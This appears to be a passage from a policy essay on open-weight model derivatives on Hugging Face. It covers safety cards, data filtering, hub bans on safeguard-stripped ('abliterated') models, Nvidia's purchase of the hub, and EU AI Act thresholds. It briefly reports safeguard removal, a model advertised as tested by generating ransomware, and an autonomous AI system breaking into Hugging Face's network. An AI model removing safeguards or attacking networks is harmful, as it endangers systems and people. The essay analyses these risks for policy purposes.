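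Developers who release derivatives could refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word. They would need to repeat the safety evaluation after any significant change, and Chae and colleagues suggest at least a spot check after any fine-tuning. Such testing could have caught the Llama derivatives whose makers seem to have started from a version without safeguards.

The card has a section for anything the releaser did not test, so readers could tell a skipped test from an unreported one. It would also give researchers the data they need to see whether testing falls as crowding rises.

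However, a card would do little to slow a race, because filling in its nine parts, with dozens of boxes to tick, takes time. Releasers already find the risk section of an ordinary model card difficult, so many would probably leave a safety card blank or fill it in carelessly. In the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, raising the fixed effort required for each study improved research by discouraging many small studies. A compulsory card might similarly reduce the number of near-identical uploads, but it would also drive away hobbyists who make useful models.

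Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and that compulsory disclosure has often failed to help consumers. But they argue that people who build on open models are more expert than ordinary consumers, and that audits or checks by the hub could back up the safety card. They also suggest rewarding good documentation with badges or better placement in search results. Unlike a voluntary card that nobody reads, this would directly address the lack of reward. They list the effect of such measures on misuse as an open question, so the case for safety cards still rests on argument rather than results.

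### When users want the safeguards gone

None of these measures would stop people from removing safeguards on purpose. Someone doing so would use an embargo to remove refusals more thoroughly and would willingly report the result on a safety card.

Developers of base models can make removing safeguards harder or less rewarding. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so defences can only increase the effort required. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards exposes less harmful knowledge. The paper cites studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also one in which a version of the method did not work for gpt-oss.

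Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, which also makes the model less useful to honest researchers in that field. It is unclear how well filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Casper and colleagues also recommend that developers tamper with their own models before release to see how dangerous a modified version could be. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training versions of it for biology and hacking. This approach assumes that people will inevitably make derivatives without the safeguards, and it helps developers decide whether to publish the weights, which they can't undo.

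### What Hugging Face bans and removes

Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In his report on stripped models, Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for those purposes. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, similarly prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code that both security researchers and criminals could use.

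Hugging Face's rules give it a lot of discretion. The page *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms, lists the company's powers to remove content and to suspend or close accounts. The policy also requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to reduce the risk that it could produce child sexual abuse material or terrorist content. This is close to a requirement for safety testing, although ConductAtlas's label for the clause suggests that it applies only to Australian users.

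In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its producer, Audnai, had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai was still available, though users had to accept conditions first. Another producer was advertising a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

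Producers may therefore have learned from the removal to choose a different name. A ban on models marketed for attacks is fairly easy to enforce, but a producer can comply by deleting a few words from the model's page. A ban on all stripped models would be harder to evade, and Hugging Face could start with the thousands that carry tags such as "uncensored".

One objection to a broader ban is that people can remove safeguards themselves, in minutes for some models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Stokel-Walker that there is still a difference between a determined criminal doing this and a hub distributing the result to everyone. The difference is probably greatest for very large models, because few people have the hardware to modify them.

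Defenders of stripped models can also cite a recent example from Hugging Face. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, describes how an autonomous AI system broke into the company's network in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this failed, presumably because the large amounts of real attack material it sent them set off their safeguards. Boudier's account appears on Hugging Face's blog, in a guide to running open models, but other security teams could face the same problem.

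A ban on one hub can also move models to another. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Bans still make models harder to find, and most users of a large hub probably won't follow a banned model to an obscure hub. But the Civitai case suggests that the number of models removed from one site is a poor measure of a ban's effect.

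### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face controls the rankings, the upload process and the content rules, so most of these remedies depend on its owner. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December, but EconoTimes reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

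The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would give the company control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department's questions concern competition, and approval would not settle how Hugging Face treats unsafe models.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. Huang also expects Nvidia to help improve safety and model evaluation, but gives no details and commits to nothing on rankings or content rules. Nvidia could easily afford automatic refusal tests, since testing every new model at $14 each would cost about 0.15% of the purchase price a year. It has less reason to remove popular models, because it sells chips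 that people use to run them.

### When European law applies to a derivative

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who significantly modifies such a model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that, as a guide, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

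Typical derivatives fall far below the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The computing needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a full fine-tune would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens uses 1/50,000 of that. Compressing a model, merging it with another or editing out its refusals takes little or no training.

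If a releaser can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. For most models, this is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 7,000 times what the fine-tune in the example would need. For the most powerful models, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

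Crossing the threshold would not usually create a duty to test refusals either. Chae and colleagues explain that providers of openly licensed models are generally exempt from having to give technical documentation to those who build on their models. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

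Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy. A rule based on the amount of computing used would catch a long, harmless fine-tune on medical text well before it caught a model whose producer had edited out its refusals in ten minutes. It would also place legal duties on individuals, who release most ready-to-use models and rarely have a lawyer. A rule based on how a modification affects safeguards would be better targeted, but it would need an exception for safety researchers, and regulators would struggle to enforce it against anonymous accounts in other countries.

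Regulators can reach a hub more easily than they can reach its users. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about a finding by AI Forensics, a watchdog, that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site would readily undress a picture of a woman (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The European Commission was also examining the findings. It pointed to the AI Act and to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Such pressure could lead a hub to test popular models itself, which would spare hobbyists the work. It could also lead the hub to remove anything that might cause trouble, including models that security teams and researchers need.
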